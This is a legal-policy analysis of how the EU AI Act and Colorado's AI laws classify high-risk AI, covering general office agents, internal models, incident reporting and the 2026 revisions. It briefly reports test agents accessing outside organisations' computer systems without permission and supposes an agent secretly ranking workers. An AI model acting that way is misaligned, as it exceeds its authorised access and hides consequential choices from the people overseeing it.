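Suppose a software company sells an agent for "any office task". The agent runs on a general-purpose model that another company trained. In 2028, when the high-risk duties for hiring will apply, an employer asks the agent to pick the ten best of 200 applicants for one vacancy. The agent scores each applicant against the job description, and a recruiter interviews the top ten.

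### Ranking 200 applicants

The provider, here the company that sells the agent, sets the intended purpose. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use", but an agent for any office task has no specific context. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat such an agent's purpose as covering everything offices do, including hiring, though one could also say that the provider hasn't specified a purpose at all.

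Annex III's employment entry covers systems "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons". The European Commission's examples include a system that scores applicants' answers and ranks the applicants to determine who gets an interview. The entry applies even though evaluating people is only one of the agent's purposes.

A system on the list can still escape high-risk status through an exemption in Article 6(3). DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) sets out four alternative conditions: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in people's decisions without influencing them, or prepares for an assessment that a person carries out. In every case, it must not materially influence the decision.

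The agent does not qualify for the exemption because its scores influenced who got an interview, and 190 people lost their chance of one. Even without that influence, it would not qualify, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how well they will perform at work. Scoring applicants is a clear case.

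The same agent could do other work on the same vacancy without being high-risk. The Commission would exempt a tool that schedules interviews, checks an applicant's professional accreditation against an official register, or organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. A tool that only looks for discriminatory wording in a job advertisement falls outside the employment entry. An agent might do all of this and then rank the applicants. But a provider that wants the exemption has to document its reasons before it sells the product and register the system in an EU database. It would struggle to describe "any office task" as narrow.

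The agent is therefore high-risk, and the company that sells it, the "provider", has most of the duties, including risk management, documentation and testing. The employer is a "deployer", an organisation that uses the system in its work. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the agent performs, and report serious incidents.

If the seller has excluded hiring in every document it publishes, the agent is not high-risk when the employer buys it. But under Article 25, anyone who modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. An employer that uses the agent to rank applicants anyway could have to document and test software it did not build and cannot inspect.

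Article 25 normally requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one and supply the necessary information. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. So when such an exclusion moves the provider's duties to the employer, the employer also loses its right to the information it would need to fulfil them.

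Typing a request into an agent may not count as modifying its purpose. The Act has a separate concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that under the draft guidelines such misuse is not in itself part of a system's intended purpose. If the employer is only misusing the agent, the employer might not become a provider, and then nobody has a provider's duties for the ranking.

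| How the seller presents the agent | High-risk under the draft guidelines? | Who has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Advertises it for recruitment | Yes | The seller |
| Advertises it for any office task and does not limit its use | Yes | The seller |
| Excludes hiring in the terms of service, but shows it ranking applicants in a video | Yes | The seller |
| Excludes hiring clearly in all its materials | Not when sold | The employer, if ranking applicants modifies the purpose |

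The company that trained the underlying model keeps its separate duties in all four cases. The strictest duties apply to models above the computation threshold. Secure Privacy, a firm that sells compliance software, estimates that roughly 5 to 15 providers worldwide currently have such models. None of these duties requires the model's developer to check whether the agent treats the 200 applicants fairly.

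This division of duties between model and system works badly when the employer takes over the seller's duties. The employer has not built anything on the model, so it may not be among the companies the model's developer must inform.

The Commission could solve part of this problem in the separate guidelines it is preparing on Article 25, by specifying when an ordinary request to an agent changes the agent's purpose. But the original provider's release from the duty to share information is in the Act, so removing it would take an amendment.

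### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The rule that makes hiring part of a general agent's purpose comes from paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026, more than three months late. The rule applies particularly when high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. DLA Piper thinks this effectively creates a presumption against broadly marketed tools.

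No final version of the guidelines appears to have come out by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page for companies, still described the text as a draft open to comments until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, the Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. Even then, only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so a company that classifies its product differently will need to have documented good reasons.

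Two days after publication, Smith (2026) wrote in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that paragraph 12 changes what some people had assumed about general assistants. Large AI companies objected that the paragraph goes too far. After the first meeting of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, Forum member abeldantas described their argument in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. The companies say that a general model can be used for any task, so a literal reading would make almost all of them high-risk and leave nothing of the separate category for general-purpose models.

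abeldantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative, replies that paragraph 12 does not make a system high-risk merely because it is capable. A provider can stay out by limiting the high-risk uses, and AI companies already know how to limit their products, since they train them to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions.

The reply is right about the text, since paragraph 12 is also about systems and the duties attached to a model still apply whatever happens to the product built on it. The comparison with bombs is less convincing, because a request for bomb-making instructions is usually easy to recognise, whereas a request to rank applicants looks much like other office work. A recruiter could remove the word "applicant" and ask which of 200 documents best matches a description. An agent that refused all such requests would be of little use for comparing suppliers or research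 papers.

The companies have a point about the amount of work. An agent for any office task might be used for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and assessing benefit claims, all of which are on the list. Its provider would have to show that the agent meets the requirements for each use. Business associations called something close to this "virtually impossible" in 2022, but the provider can now avoid the work by excluding those uses.

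The opposite objection, which researchers raised during the negotiations in 2023, is that providers can avoid the rules with a disclaimer. The Commission's partial answer is that an exclusion in the terms of service does not help a provider that advertises the excluded use. DLA Piper notes that many providers advertise their general tools for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. To rely on a disclaimer, they would have to stop doing so and would lose some sales.

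But the draft calls for limits that are "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials", without stating that the software has to enforce them. A careful company could exclude hiring in every brochure and contract, leave the agent unchanged, and sell it to employers who use it for hiring anyway. The draft is therefore stricter towards providers who say too much or too little about hiring than towards those whose documents thoroughly exclude it.

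Paragraph 12 is a reasonable way to deal with broad marketing, but the Court of Justice might not accept it. The Act's definition of intended purpose refers to the use the provider "specified", and elsewhere in the draft the European Commission says that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III unless its intended purpose includes a listed use. A provider could argue that the Commission, not the provider, specified hiring as a use.

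Interpreting the Act differently would help less with a provider that consistently excludes hiring but knows that customers ignore the exclusion. Its usage records might show thousands of employers ranking applicants, but the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider tells people, and usage records are not among the sources listed in the definition. Legislators would probably have to change the definition to make providers responsible for uses they have excluded but know about.

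### Agents that change task while running

A provider has to decide whether its system is high-risk before putting it on the market. But what an agent will do may not be settled until someone has given it a goal and it has started work.

A warehouse manager might ask an agent to draw up next month's shifts and reduce no-shows. The agent could copy last month's schedule and send more reminders, or it could score workers on punctuality and past absences and give the best shifts to the highest scorers. The second method is almost the same as one of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system, a scheduler that ranks workers by their behaviour and gives lower-ranked workers fewer and less important shifts. The manager would not have asked for this method and might never find out that the agent used it.

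The draft guidelines deal well with one kind of agent, the kind that shares a task with other agents. When several AI systems jointly influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as a single system. An employer therefore can't have one agent extract facts from job applications, another score them and a third draw up a shortlist, and then claim that each performs only a narrow task. The draft explicitly applies this rule to agents whose linked actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose".

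The warehouse agent shows the limit of that phrase, since nobody intended it to rank workers. Its classification would depend on how the provider described its uses, even if the agent did the same thing in each case. If the provider sold it for all office work, paragraph 12 would make it high-risk from the start. If the provider excluded the management of workers everywhere, the agent would not be high-risk when sold, and it is hard to say that the manager changed its purpose by asking for a schedule.

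A similar problem affects how the Commission decides which workplace tools are high-risk. DLA Piper reads the draft as giving more weight to a tool's actual role in decisions than to the provider's description of it. This is a sensible way to identify tools that affect people's careers, but the provider has to classify the tool before selling it, when it cannot yet observe that role.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, that the problem is more fundamental. In their account, the Act assumes a chain that runs from model provider to system provider to deployer. Agents operate autonomously across changing tasks and contexts, so they do not fit neatly into either the high-risk category or the category of general-purpose models, and much of the risk depends on how customers deploy them.

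Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell AI products, were among the members that supported the project, although CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents. The argument is sound but easy to overstate, because the Act does cover agents. An agent is an AI system, it can be high-risk, and the model inside it can be subject to separate duties. But an agent has no stable purpose, and neither set of rules gives it one. The rules for models apply regardless of use, while the rules for high-risk systems depend on a purpose defined before the agent's uses are settled.

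Meyers and colleagues also found a gap in the Act's rules for products already on sale. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them, keep logs and report serious incidents, and providers of models with systemic risk have comparable duties. Providers of other general-purpose models do not, and the Act does not require them to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on their models. If the warehouse agent is not classified as high-risk and runs on one of these models, people who notice it treating workers badly may have no duty to tell anyone who could fix it.

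The paper proposes relying less on fixed roles. Before a product goes on sale, the law can still give one company the main responsibility, which avoids duplicated work. Afterwards, every company in the chain should share what the others need to deal with problems. The paper recommends that legislators set general principles for this and that the AI Office issue guidance on applying them, including to general-purpose systems. It also warns that parts of the Act, including the computation thresholds, risk "locking in specific technological and business configurations".

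Much of this could happen without an amendment. The Commission can publish templates for sharing information, and it has already made clear that splitting a task between agents does not help. But the Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider sets before the sale, and guidelines can't change that timing. Legislators would have to amend the Act to make duties start when an agent takes up a sensitive task. They would also have to decide who must notice that the task has changed, because the provider may no longer be involved and the customer may not be watching.

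### Models that stay inside the company

Selling an agent gives the law a clear point at which to start applying. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing gained access to outside organisations' computer systems without permission, and Google later reported a similar incident. The legal question was whether the AI Act applied at all to models still in testing, since many of its duties depend on placing a product on the market.

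Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August. It can evaluate models, including before release, restrict their availability, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. On 29 August, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed the first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Zhang Ying's analysis for the Chinese news site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

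In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on the Euronews story, both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen has not named the companies, but she has said that the first requests cover outside evaluation, monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

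Asking for information does not establish that the Act covers the models in question, and there is a fairly strong case that it does not. Zhang points out that the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market. A model that a company is still testing may therefore not count as a general-purpose model, and the company may not count as a provider. Another article excludes research, testing and development before release from the whole Act.

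That exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system "for its intended purpose" outside the laboratory. An agent that accidentally leaves a test and reaches a real company's computers is not undergoing such a trial, so the old concept of intended purpose again keeps this limit on the exclusion from applying.

The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not settled what the AI Office may do about a model before its release. He attributed the difficulty to the Act being product legislation.

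The Commission's view works best for a model that the company later sells, because once the model is on the market, it is reasonable to ask how the company handled risks during training. The view works less well for a research model that never goes on sale, because there is no release from which the duties could extend back to training.

The Act may cover some models that are never sold. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume the Act exempts models they keep in-house. One basis for this is the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the guidelines count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

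An AI company might use an unreleased model to run part of a chatbot service that Europeans pay for. The Act could well cover that model, even though nobody outside the company can use it directly. A model used only in experiments is a much harder case. Models that help develop the next model fall between these two cases. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes this use as one of the most consequential. It is unclear whether such work is "essential" to a product that does not exist yet.

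Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, also published the most detailed legal analysis of the question. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act's rules on scope so that they cover internal use. A chapter then tests these readings against likely objections, particularly the exception for scientific research and development. Even a careful argument for coverage needs this much interpretation, which suggests that the Act was not written with internally used models in mind.

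Even if the Act applies, some of its remedies suit these models poorly. The AI Office can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but a company can't recall a model it never sold. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that providers could also say they have shut a model down and are using a different one. Fines and demands for information would be more useful.

The Commission can probably cover internal models that support a commercial service by interpreting "placing on the market" broadly, as it has begun to do. For models that a company only tests or studies, it would be safer to amend the Act so that training or internal use triggers its obligations on its own. Such wording is possible, since Zhang notes that Illinois's AI safety law includes development among its triggers, although the main disclosure duties in American state laws still begin with deployment.

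### Whether such incidents must be reported

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. OpenAI told the AI Office about its July incident. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required a report in that case but might not require one for future incidents.

A company's duty to report an incident depends largely on which models are involved. OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, says that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the July incident. A provider clearly has reporting duties when a model already on the market takes part in an incident. But if only an internal research model takes part, the company can argue that it is not the provider of any covered model and has nothing to report, even though the danger to the public may be the same.

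The Commission does not seem to accept that tests are exempt. Soares reports that it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit the report that the Act required about an earlier incident in May. If the Commission puts this position into guidelines and the courts agree, companies will at least know that an incident during testing can count under the Act.

The Act's definition of a serious incident also limits reporting because it requires a serious outcome, such as harm to someone's health, serious damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that enters another company's systems and is stopped within minutes may cause none of these, even though regulators would learn a good deal from a report. Guidelines can explain what counts as serious damage, but they can't extend the definition to near misses, so requiring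 companies to report those would mean amending the Act. The voluntary code of practice already goes further, since OpenAI, Anthropic and the other signatories of its safety chapter have committed to reporting cyber incidents.

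## What holds the categories in place, and what the 2026 revisions changed

Some gaps in the AI Act can be closed only by amending it. EU legislators amended it in 2026, signing the Digital Omnibus on AI on 8 July, 25 days before the duties for hiring and other listed uses were due to start. Colorado had replaced its own law on high-risk AI in May, 47 days before that law was due to start. Both the amended AI Act and Colorado's new law still sort AI by use.

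Whether this persistence amounts to lock-in depends on what people have already built on the categories. The things most likely to hold the categories in place are technical standards, certifying bodies, companies' spending on compliance, regulators' staff and expertise, other laws that refer to them, and foreign laws that copy them.

### Technical standards

Many of the AI Act's requirements are general, such as an appropriate level of accuracy. Harmonised standards turn these requirements into procedures that companies can follow, and a company that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply. If legislators replaced the categories, any standards written for them would lose some of their value, and so would the work companies had done to adopt those standards.

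Little would be lost yet if the categories changed, because most of the harmonised standards are still in development. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed both of their 2025 deadlines, and by October 2026 there was only one harmonised standard, according to the European Parliament briefing.

The finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning a company's procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the standards bodies adopted it in July and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after a Commission decision. The standard is not specific to any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). A company could therefore keep most of these procedures if the law sorted AI by its abilities instead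 of its uses.

Later standards may depend more on the categories. The Act ties performance to intended purpose, so a standard for measuring accuracy will probably have to start from that purpose.

The Commission had still not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, which leaves companies with only the voluntary code of practice. If this continues, companies will have a reason to prefer the use-based rules, because complying with them will become more predictable than complying with the rules for models. But the rules for models may also stay easier to change, because no company will have a presumption of conformity to lose in a revision.

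Standards can also gain defenders as they are written, because companies that send experts to the committees can steer the drafts towards methods they already use. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this happens. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

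### Certifying bodies

EU governments authorise organisations called notified bodies to check certain products before companies sell them. These bodies have a commercial reason to defend high-risk categories that require their checks, but of the eight areas in Annex III, only biometrics can currently require an outside check. A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants checks its own compliance, so notified bodies have little direct stake in the hiring category.

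The EU's Omnibus added a list of codes that a certifier must use to specify which systems it is competent to assess. Eleven codes correspond to product laws, three to kinds of biometric system and eight to kinds of technology. An organisation that wants to assess medical devices containing a language model would apply under the code for medical devices and the one for generative AI. Another code covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI".

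The technology codes are a small exception to the Act's approach because they classify AI by how it works. A certifier that hires experts on generative AI could use their expertise under many other sets of rules, whereas its authorisation for a particular product law is much less useful elsewhere.

The Omnibus also helps existing certifiers enter the market. They can apply once under both the AI Act and the relevant product law, if that law allows it, and for 18 months some can assess high-risk AI under their existing authorisations. This should ease a shortage of certifiers, but it also means that many of them will be organisations whose main business comes from older laws, so the AI Act created only part of their interest in product categories.

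### Compliance spending

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that compliance will cost €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. A company with ten such systems would pay roughly €240,000 to €400,000.

If the categories changed, companies would also lose less than they had spent. They could still use their logs, security measures and records of training data. They would lose mainly the work that depends on the old classification, such as a legal analysis of whether a product falls under Annex III.

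Many existing systems will not incur these costs. If a company sells a ranking tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to it only if the company later makes significant changes to its design. Selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This exemption keeps spending down, but it also creates the kind of interest that the third test for lock-in requires, because a company with an exempt product has an advantage over newcomers that a new law could take away. The advantage would go mostly to narrow AI. A ranking tool can stay the same for years, while a general assistant whose maker replaces the underlying model every few months would probably lose the exemption quickly. This is still a prediction, since the deadline is a year away.

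### Regulators' staff and expertise

Officials who have spent years applying a set of categories may resist replacing them. But many of the relevant officials were not yet in place in July 2026, and the Omnibus cites the slow creation of national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

Colorado's new regulator is probably too small to become an obstacle to reform. The General Assembly gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

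Regulators can also build expertise that favours change. The Omnibus strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which already supervised general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the Office is now the only supervisor of a system built on such a model if the same company or corporate group developed both. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect offices, demand access to systems and impose fines.

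OpenAI will therefore deal mainly with one regulator for both ChatGPT and the model inside it. That regulator's staff will see where the use-based rules fit general systems badly, and they may advocate different ones. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum at a November meeting on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, none of which is tied to a particular use.

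The Forum gives companies and campaigners a formal role under the Act. Uuk also reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. These groups would probably oppose repeal, but their support for enforcement doesn't show that they want to keep the Act's definition of intended purpose.

### Links from other laws

The Omnibus added several links between laws, which are the easiest of these feedbacks to count. Seven articles of the EU's aviation regulation now require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules about AI safety components. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which those requirements apply directly, but ordered the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

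These links also embedded intended purpose more deeply in 2026, in Bell's terms, making it harder to remove. The aviation articles use the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which now depends partly on intended purpose. A component counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A legislature that replaced intended purpose would therefore have to consider the effect on aircraft.

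Legislators changed the definition because they thought the old one was unclear and might make too many systems high-risk. The new version excludes AI used only for convenience or efficiency unless its failure would be dangerous. Relying on purpose makes sense for something like a sensor that stops a machine when someone's hand is in the way, because its purpose is obvious. But the change also makes more of the law depend on purpose, a concept that fits general systems badly.

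None of the new links from aviation or machinery law depends on Annex III. Legislators could rewrite the entry on hiring without touching either.

### Copying abroad

If other governments copy a category, companies can reuse their compliance work in several places, and changing the category in one place becomes less attractive. Colorado's first law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), closely resembled the AI Act. It regulated "high-risk" systems and defined an AI system in nearly the same words. The shared definition is weak evidence of copying, because both laws follow the definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The exemptions are better evidence. Like the EU, Colorado exempted systems intended for a "narrow procedural task", and it had a similar exemption for detecting patterns in past decisions.

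Two years later, Colorado dropped the term "high-risk" and the shared definition but kept an exemption for narrow procedural tasks. The state was evidently able to change its terms even though they resembled the EU's.

### Where the feedbacks are strongest

| Feedback | Kind of evidence | Support for listed uses such as hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Measured: one in force | Weak, since it applies to any sector |
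| Certifying bodies | The legal role is clear, but their influence is only plausible | Only for biometrics |
| Company spending | An official estimate | Probably modest before December 2027 |
| Regulators | Colorado's budget is known, but resistance to change is only plausible | Weak in Colorado, uncertain in the EU |
| Links from other laws | Measured: they can be counted in the texts | None from the new aviation and machinery provisions |
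| Copying abroad | Similar wording in one state | Weak, since Colorado later dropped much of it |

The measured feedbacks mostly support the rules for regulated products, where classifying systems by purpose works fairly well. They give much less support to the listed uses, which are harder to apply to general systems. Lock-in is therefore not yet a good explanation for why the hiring category has survived.

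### What the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by a year. It also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, and those that make child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

The 2026 revisions did not change Annex III. The amendments follow the order of the Act and go directly from Annex I to Annex VIII. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text still lists the eight areas in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The number of separate uses within those areas had already grown from 21 to 25 before the Act's adoption in 2024.

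The new bans show that legislators knew of an alternative to intended purpose. A company breaks them if making such images is the system's intended purpose, or if the system's design or capabilities make them a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company has not taken adequate precautions. Excluding the use in a brochure would not be enough to avoid the bans. The same regulation left the definition of intended purpose unchanged.

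If they had applied the same test to hiring, the maker of an office agent that can easily rank applicants would have to prevent it from doing so or meet the high-risk requirements, whatever its sales material said. That would deal with a seller who excludes hiring on paper but knows that customers ignore the exclusion. But the test suits intimate images better, because companies can block nearly all requests for them without making their products less useful, and they can't do the same with requests to rank things.

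Legislators also amended Article 25, under which a customer can take over the provider's duties. The article now specifies that the original provider must supply documentation, warnings about known weaknesses and access for testing. Providers that refuse can be fined. But legislators kept the exception for providers that have clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, rather than that it classifies them badly. Calling the changes cosmetic is fair for the listed uses, where little changed except the dates. It is less fair for the product rules and the AI Office, since the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component and changed who supervises many general systems.

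For the second test of lock-in, the Omnibus is stronger evidence than the original negotiations. By 2026 general assistants were ordinary office software, and legislators were already rewriting the definitions and the article that caused some of the difficulty. They had also just written a test that did not depend only on purpose. But the amendment was hurried, its stated aim was to simplify the Act's implementation, and many legislators probably did not see it as a chance to reconsider the Act's structure.

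### Colorado's two lists

Colorado's 2024 act set its main duties to begin on 1 February 2026, but the state later postponed them to 30 June. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Legislators introduced the replacement four days later.

Both acts apply to decisions that affect people's access to particular opportunities and services:

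| 2024 act | 2026 act | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Education enrolment or opportunity | Education enrolment or opportunity | None |
| Employment or an employment opportunity | The same, if it may create an employer-employee relationship | Narrower |
| Financial or lending service | Financial or lending service | None |
| Essential government service | Essential government services and public benefits | Broader or clearer |
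| Health-care services | Health-care services | Same words, but new exemptions |
| Housing | Lease or purchase of residential property in Colorado | Narrower |
| Insurance | Insurance, including pricing, coverage and claims | More detailed, but new exemptions |
| Legal service | Not listed | Removed |

The new act keeps seven of the eight categories introduced by the law it replaced. Some now cover less than their names suggest. For example, the new employment category probably leaves out independent contractors. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the act's allowances for health-care organisations, insurers, lenders, schools and medical devices were missing or less developed in the old law. Most of the act's duties do not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. Insurers subject to an existing Colorado rule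 on algorithms count as complying with the act in their insurance business.

The duties changed much more than the list. Under the 2024 act, a company that used a high-risk system would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme and assess the system's impact every year. The 2026 act requires the company to tell people that it is using automated technology and, if the decision goes against them, to explain within 30 days what role the technology played. They can then ask for a person to review the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable.

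The new act also deals more directly with general assistants. If a recruiter pasted job applications into a chatbot, the act's exemption for chatbots would probably no longer apply, and the employer would have to notify the applicants. The chatbot's maker would not have to provide documentation unless it had sold or promoted the product for such decisions. The employer's duties depend on how it uses the chatbot, which avoids the European difficulty of deciding whether the recruiter has changed the product's purpose.

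### Why Colorado could start again

Low sunk costs help explain how Colorado could discard its law so easily, but not why legislators kept the categories, which they could have changed just as easily.

Low compliance costs do not explain the difference from the EU either. The EU's high-risk duties had not started when legislators signed the Omnibus, and companies in neither place had spent a year complying. Unlike the other case, the EU had other parts of the Act in force, 27 governments to satisfy and standards in development. How much each of these mattered cannot be determined from only two cases that differ in so many ways.

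Industry pressure is a strong rival explanation for the narrower duties. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* notes that businesses had criticised the 2024 act's requirements for risk management and impact assessments. The 2026 act dropped both. In December 2024, the software association BSA (2024) sent Colorado a marked-up version of the 2024 act, asking the state to limit "high-risk" to systems specifically designed or modified to make consequential decisions. The 2026 act did not adopt that wording, but it limited developers' duties to tools marketed, configured or sold for such decisions.

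BSA's proposal was still based on use. Companies that sell general software have good reason to want duties to depend on a specific purpose, since their products usually have none. BSA and its allies had defended a similar position in Europe in 2022. The companies' interest helps keep use-based categories in place, but it comes from their products, not from compliance with an existing AI law, so it does not meet the third test.

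Federal pressure helps explain the timing. x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, had challenged the 2024 act in court, and the Trump administration had issued an order challenging state AI laws. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general said he would not enforce the act that summer. A narrower act was a less obvious target, although in May Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that x.AI's case might still delay the new one. But the pressure to revise the law predated the court order. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) describes two years of delays and failed amendments before the replacement.

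None of this required Colorado to keep education, housing or lending on its list. The simplest explanation is that legislators still thought these decisions mattered most. Other laws have long prohibited discrimination in several of the same areas, and the 2026 act lets people keep suing under them. Legislators may also have kept the categories out of habit. Senator Rodriguez was the first sponsor of both bills, and it is easier to edit a list than to think of a new way to divide up AI. That would be mild path dependence, since little prevented a different choice.

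### Whether the EU's delay keeps reform cheap

The delay could make the AI Act easier to revise, because companies will not pay the full cost of compliance until the duties begin. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks were pleased with the extra time. Some companies may postpone spending even longer, because legislators who have moved a deadline once might move it again.

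But other people will keep building on the categories in the meantime. Standards bodies are still drafting, and certifiers will apply for authorisation under the new codes. The Omnibus also gives the Commission several jobs that depend on the existing structure:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Guidelines on applying the AI Act alongside product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules on which AI Act duties overlap with product laws |
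| 2 September 2027 | Guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale |
| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements in machinery law begin to apply |

Under the switching-cost model described earlier, the delay slows the growth of costs for companies but not for public bodies. It also gives companies a reason to launch products before December 2027, and those that do will have an interest in keeping their exemption.

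The delay probably keeps reform fairly easy for about a year and makes it harder afterwards. An amendment that moved as quickly as the Omnibus would have to start by about mid-April 2027 to change the listed uses before the duties for them begin. A proposal to replace the categories would be much more controversial than a change of dates, so the Commission would realistically have to start sooner.

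## Whether rules should classify uses, models or developers

The AI Act will probably stay fairly easy to reform for about a year, but that matters only if there is a better way to classify AI than by use. A law could instead put duties on models above a technical threshold, on the companies that develop the most advanced models, or on systems that act with more than a certain degree of independence.

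### The case for classifying uses

Credit scores, tenant checks and hiring tools all help someone make a decision about a person, so they raise similar worries about fairness and explanation. Wang and colleagues think this common function allowed one set of rules to cover narrow AI in many fields. General models have no common function, and Wang and colleagues expect rules based on their technical features to cover many systems while doing little about any particular harm. For example, a threshold for training computation could cover a harmless climate model but miss a bot that spreads false stories and took little computation to train.

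Companies can also avoid a technical rule by changing the technology. Wang and colleagues give the example of European law on genetically modified crops, which targets plants altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and still got the traits they wanted. Those crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law targets.

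*Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) starts from the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. For a hiring tool, someone can at least ask how often it rejects good applicants and what happens to them. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so Ebers doubts that anyone can define its "systemic" risks precisely enough to regulate them by probability and severity. He concludes that the Act's duties for the most advanced models are inconsistent with a risk-based approach. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, supported the research, which Ebers describes as independent.

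This shows that the duties don't fit one method of regulation, not that they are unnecessary. Nobody can calculate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, but that doesn't make the probability small. Ebers also accepts that risk-based regulation handles unknown risks poorly and usually needs other rules alongside it.

Ebers objects that Annex III decides in advance which types of system are dangerous, without assessing the actual system. A tool that finds duplicate records can fall under the list because of the sector it is used in, and its provider then has to document why it deserves an exemption. A robot that chats with elderly people in care, however, may face few duties if it is not a medical device. Judging each system separately would match duties to risk more closely, but companies would find it harder to know in advance whether their systems are covered.

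These arguments support classifying AI by use, but a rule doesn't have to rely on the seller's stated purpose to determine that use. Colorado's 2026 act puts duties on the employer, who knows what its recruiters use a general assistant for. General systems therefore cause problems mainly for rules that depend on knowing the use before the sale. Rules for the decision-maker still work as long as they require only what the decision-maker can do, so they could require an employer to explain a rejection but not to retrain the model.

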